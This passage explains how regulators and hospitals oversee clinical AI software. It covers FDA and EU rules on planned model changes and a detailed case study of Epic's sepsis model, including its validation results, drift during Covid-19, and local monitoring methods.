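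The maker can't use the plan to lower the standard in small steps, because another company that cites the device as a predicate has to compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The FDA also wants users to know that a device has such a plan and to receive information about updates. The hospital has to act on that information, and the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance recommends a channel that lets a supplier's update prompt an unscheduled check.

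In the EU, the maker has to tell its notified body about substantial changes, and the notified body decides whether they need further assessment. Once the AI Act's duties apply to devices, a change that the maker planned and included in the original assessment won't count as a substantial modification under that Act.

Change control plans cover changes the maker makes to a model. A model can also get worse without being modified, because the patient population has changed.

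### Checking the software at each hospital

Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, included a sepsis model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The FDA had not reviewed it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model did this:

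| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, so the alerts could have helped in about 7% of sepsis cases. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers.

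Epic replied that users needed to tune the model to their hospital before going live, and that the researchers had not done so. Tuning the threshold would not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently, which probably explains part of the gap. Epic's model used antibiotic orders among its inputs, so some of its apparent foresight came from doctors who had already acted. A later Michigan study found that the model's predictions were close to chance when it counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

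In April 2020 the same hospital switched the alerts off because its patients had changed. Covid-19 had brought in many people with fevers, and the model was raising too many false alarms. Across 24 US hospitals, the number of sepsis alerts a day rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

A weak model can still be useful. In a randomised test at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw Epic's alert, and 3.0 hours when they did not. A local check therefore has to cover both the alert's accuracy and how staff respond to it.

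A hospital can do this in stages, running the software first on its own past records and then on current patients with the alerts hidden from staff, and using the results to choose a threshold. After switching the alerts on, it counts them every week, since a sudden jump is easy to spot, and reviews sensitivity by patient group every few months. These later figures are harder to interpret, because if a nurse responds to an alert and early treatment prevents full sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record.

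In 2022 Epic released a second version of the model. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that it used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders, and that Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training addresses much of the Michigan criticism, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so good results at one hospital are weaker evidence of how well the model will work at another.

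Small hospitals have the most trouble detecting a drop in the software's sensitivity. If a hospital sees 50 cases of sepsis in a year and the software catches 40, sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The software could lose a tenth of its sensitivity the following year without anyone being able to tell. If eight such hospitals agreed to run the same version, they could pool their counts, which would narrow the interval to about 76% to 84%.
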